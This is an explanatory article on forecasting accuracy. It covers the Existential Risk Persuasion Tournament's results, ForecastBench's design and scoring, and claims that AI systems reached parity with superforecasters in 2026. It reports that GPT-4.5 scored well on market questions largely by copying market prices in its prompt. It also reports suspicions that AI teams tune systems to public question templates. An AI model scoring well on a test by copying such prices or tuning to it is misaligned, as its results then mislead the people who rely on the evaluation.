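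Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Expecting technology to advance quickly would have made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

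Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

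The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The 38 questions are too few to rule out a weak link, but so far the most accurate participants don't favour either side.

### Forecasts of AI progress since then

The institute now runs LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts of AI progress from experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who is on the panel, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

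The forecasts were much too low. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

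In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

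Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article is less systematic than the institute's scoring of the XPT, but its findings on AI are similar. The participants' own forecasts from 2023 are a reason not to infer that the worried side was also right about extinction. One proposed crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, which the sceptics thought 20% likely and the concerned group 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of existential risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, so they would be slightly less worried if it did. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, but by these estimates that should hardly affect the dispute.

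Fast progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to kill everyone. Sceptics whose low estimates depended on slow progress have good reason to raise them. Those who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone, or on people's ability to control AI, have learned much less from mathematics scores and company revenues. The METR question bears more directly on control, but it won't resolve until the end of 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up on their own questions as they resolve that year, to see whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

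## ForecastBench and how language models compare with human forecasters

The quickest way to test a language model's forecasting is to ask about events that happened after its training data ended, because the answers are already known. Most researchers did this until 2024. In the ForecastBench paper, Karger and colleagues gave three reasons to distrust the results. Each new model learns from more recent text, so a fixed set of old questions soon becomes useless. Developers' stated cut-off dates may be wrong, and later training can add newer facts, so a model may already have seen the answer. Companies also have a motive to tune their models to a known test, because they gain from high scores.

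Web search can also leak answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, by the forecasting website Metaculus, reviews earlier claims of human-level accuracy. In one study, a model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. But the researchers applied a statistical correction only to the model, which would have lost without it, with a score of 0.0999. Google also misdates some web pages, so the model's searches may have returned articles written after the events it was forecasting.

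### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench avoids the problem by using only questions about the future. Every night its software collects questions from nine sources. It had 6,435 in its bank for the first test. "Market" questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on the event. The software writes "dataset" questions itself by filling in templates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from this month's figure. Forecasters answer each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

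In its original design, ForecastBench released 1,000 questions every two weeks and gave teams 24 hours to submit a model's forecasts, too little time for people to answer them all by hand. While a market question was still open, the researchers scored forecasts against the crowd's latest estimate, then replaced that score once the answer was known. This gives quick results, but until the question resolves it penalises anyone who disagrees with the crowd, even if they turn out to be right.

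Half of the 1,000 were combination questions, which paired two ordinary questions and asked for the probability of each possible result: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If the events are unrelated, a forecaster can multiply their probabilities. For example, someone who thinks US shares have a 60% chance of reaching a record high and Spain has a 10% chance of winning the next World Cup should put the chance of both at 6%. Multiplying gives the wrong answer for a record high and a US recession, because a recession makes a record high less likely.

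### The first comparison, in 2024

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the ordinary questions to 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 in about an hour, and to 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. Each group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The best of the 17 language models was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Brier score | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
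|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over the model was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The model was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions, even though its prompt included the crowd's forecast. The best model without that forecast scored 0.136 overall. Giving models recent news articles did not improve their accuracy.

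Models did even worse on combination questions. The researchers had not asked people these questions, so they estimated human scores by multiplying each group's forecasts for the individual events as if the events were unrelated. This method should understate how well people would do, but the superforecasters' estimated score was still 0.076, compared with 0.130 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

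### Scoring forecasters who answered different questions

The models in that test are now more than two years old. Newer models answer newer questions, so a raw Brier score can't show whether a model is better or just had easier questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to address this in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Jacobs did not co-write that update or the later ones.

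ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen. The price scores 0.81, and a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64. Subtracting the price's score from hers gives an adjusted score of −0.17, which is very good. On an easy question, she might say 90% when the market says 95%, and the event happens. Her raw score is an excellent 0.01, but the price scores 0.0025, so she did slightly worse than the market. The leaderboard adds the average difficulty back to everyone's result so that the scores look like ordinary Brier scores.

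For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and chance, and estimates all the skills and difficulties together. It can do this because some forecasters answered questions from several rounds. If the superforecasters beat model A in 2024, and model B beat model A by more in 2025, then model B is probably better than the superforecasters. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they can be compared only through other forecasters in this way.

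The institute also split the results into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models as their developers supply them, without tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard is open to outside teams and allows web search, extra training, combinations of models and anything else that might help. A new entry appears only after 50 days, so that enough questions can resolve first.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

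Bastani and colleagues found that superforecasters still led in October 2025, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The public had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, and extending that trend in a straight line had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues compared this projection with public guesses of 10 to 15 years by the statistician Nate Silver and one to two years by the economist Tyler Cowen.

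Outside teams soon overtook the institute's own entries. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two outside systems had tied for second place, 0.017 points behind the superforecasters. One came from xAI, which let an early version of Grok 4.20 search the web, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The other came from Cassi, a forecasting company. Its software breaks a question into smaller ones, looks up recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate the reasoning behind them.

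In March the institute adopted a new scale, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%.

Unlike the Brier score, the index can reward exaggeration on a single question. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58% if she reports 70%, and 70% if she reports 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in a correction. The flaw matters much less on the leaderboard, where the index is calculated from an average over many questions.

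By then the projected date of parity had slipped to March 2027, or May 2027 on the new scale. Four months later, on 16 July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. Extrapolating from a few models' scores had evidently predicted the month poorly, though all the published intervals included July 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranked Cassi's system first among the AI entries, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether the superforecasters were still more accurate overall gave p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a human lead at least as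 large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time.

Such a result can't prove that the two are equal, because a test with few questions would also miss a real difference. The institute acknowledged that the margins of error overlapped substantially and said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The evidence for an AI lead was stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

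### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment Inc. replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. It objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The institute had already listed this first among its own caveats, adding that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The two organisations agree on these facts and differ mainly about whether they justify the headline.

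The company also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on the original Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine days Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and discuss each question. Still, a few days to discuss 200 questions is far from the company's usual practice. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, said that about eight superforecasters had answered each ForecastBench question, whereas even the company's smallest commissions typically use 16 or more, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 scores therefore probably understate what the best human teams can do.

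A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October update thought the comparison was unfair to the models, because it compared a single model with the median of a human crowd, and crowds usually forecast better than their individual members. That was a reasonable complaint about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions, since they often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replied that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that its clients ask about new and poorly documented situations. It also suspected AI teams of training for the dataset questions, whose templates and sources are now public. The institute planned to update those questions in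 the autumn.

### Copying the market price

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had outscored the other models on market questions, including several newer ones, largely by repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median deviation was half a percentage point. Market prices are accurate, so a model can score well by copying them without doing any forecasting.

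Good Judgment said in July that nobody had examined whether the top systems were doing the same. That overlooked the institute's January post, in which Bastani and colleagues described how Cassi's software compares its forecast with the market price and lets a model revise the forecast if the two differ a lot. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Part of the system's skill therefore comes from the people who set the price, though using the price this way isn't the same as copying it.

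In *The Copier Line*, a writer posting as Dominus (2026) calculated in August that a forecaster who simply submitted the prices in the prompt would have a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. Submitting live prices from the day the forecasts were due, ten days later, would have raised that only to 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying can't account for either result.

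Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass an ordinary significance test if tested alone. Dominus argues that this is the fair way to judge them because other people had singled them out beforehand.

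Dominus found that the superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and that some used them. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Both the superforecasters and Cassi's system were therefore trying to improve on a number that was already good. The average improvement was 0.022 Brier points for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

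Ordinary models seem much weaker at adding information beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from Vaticinus Research, reports that two years of larger models brought no improvement on this measure, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models did. If so, much of the progress on market questions has come from the specialised software around a model.

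Good Judgment's evidence that humans still lead is weak. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which superforecasters beat the market and an AI system only matched it. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, and the market gave it a little over 90%. The cut happened, but a market price of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such decision is a poor test of skill.

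### Metaculus's separate test

Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid two of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The bots may still be able to find prices for similar questions elsewhere. The main comparison is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. The score is zero if the teams were equally accurate and negative if the professionals did better.

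| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In its July reply, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that the professionals had won every time by a large margin. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a spring lead too small to distinguish from chance. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller summer lead (p = 0.935). Individual professionals kept more of an edge. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

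These results, which use current human forecasts, support the institute's judgement. They don't establish that bots and humans forecast exactly equally well, since the spring comparison used only 99 questions and its margin of error ran from a human lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2.

De Neufville once wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) concluded that they were now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August.

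The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but it had published no results by early December. Good Judgment has warned that a round with the same design would have the same flaws, so the new figures may not settle the argument unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

### Conditional and century-long questions

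Policymakers often want to know how likely an outcome is if they take a particular step. The cruxes in the AI dispute were also conditional questions. ForecastBench's combination questions tested conditional forecasting indirectly, because the chance of B given A is the chance of both divided by the chance of A. Models did badly on these questions in 2024, and the October 2025 update describes rounds of 500 market and dataset questions, with no combination questions.

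After talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the institute had tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and would improve gradually. They expected results from a new experiment within a few months.

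Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. In Alexander's example, the economy might do badly after a Democratic victory because a bad economy had led people to vote for the Democrats. Nobody can rerun the election to separate the two effects. The institute is therefore testing models on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. A game is much simpler than a country, but the tests could show how much less accurate models are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

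AI progress is another weak spot, and it matters for the XPT's central disagreement. Alexander notes that in the summer before OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the problems that year. Both groups made the same mistake, so their similar accuracy offers little protection against errors they share.

ForecastBench offers almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the year 2100. The first comparison with humans counted only dataset forecasts for dates up to 180 days ahead, and in the XPT, people's short-run accuracy had no detectable link to their estimates of long-run risk. An AI system's score on questions about events such as protests in Niger is therefore no reason to prefer its probability of human extinction to the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 6%. ForecastBench does include ten-year questions,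 the first of which will resolve in 2034.
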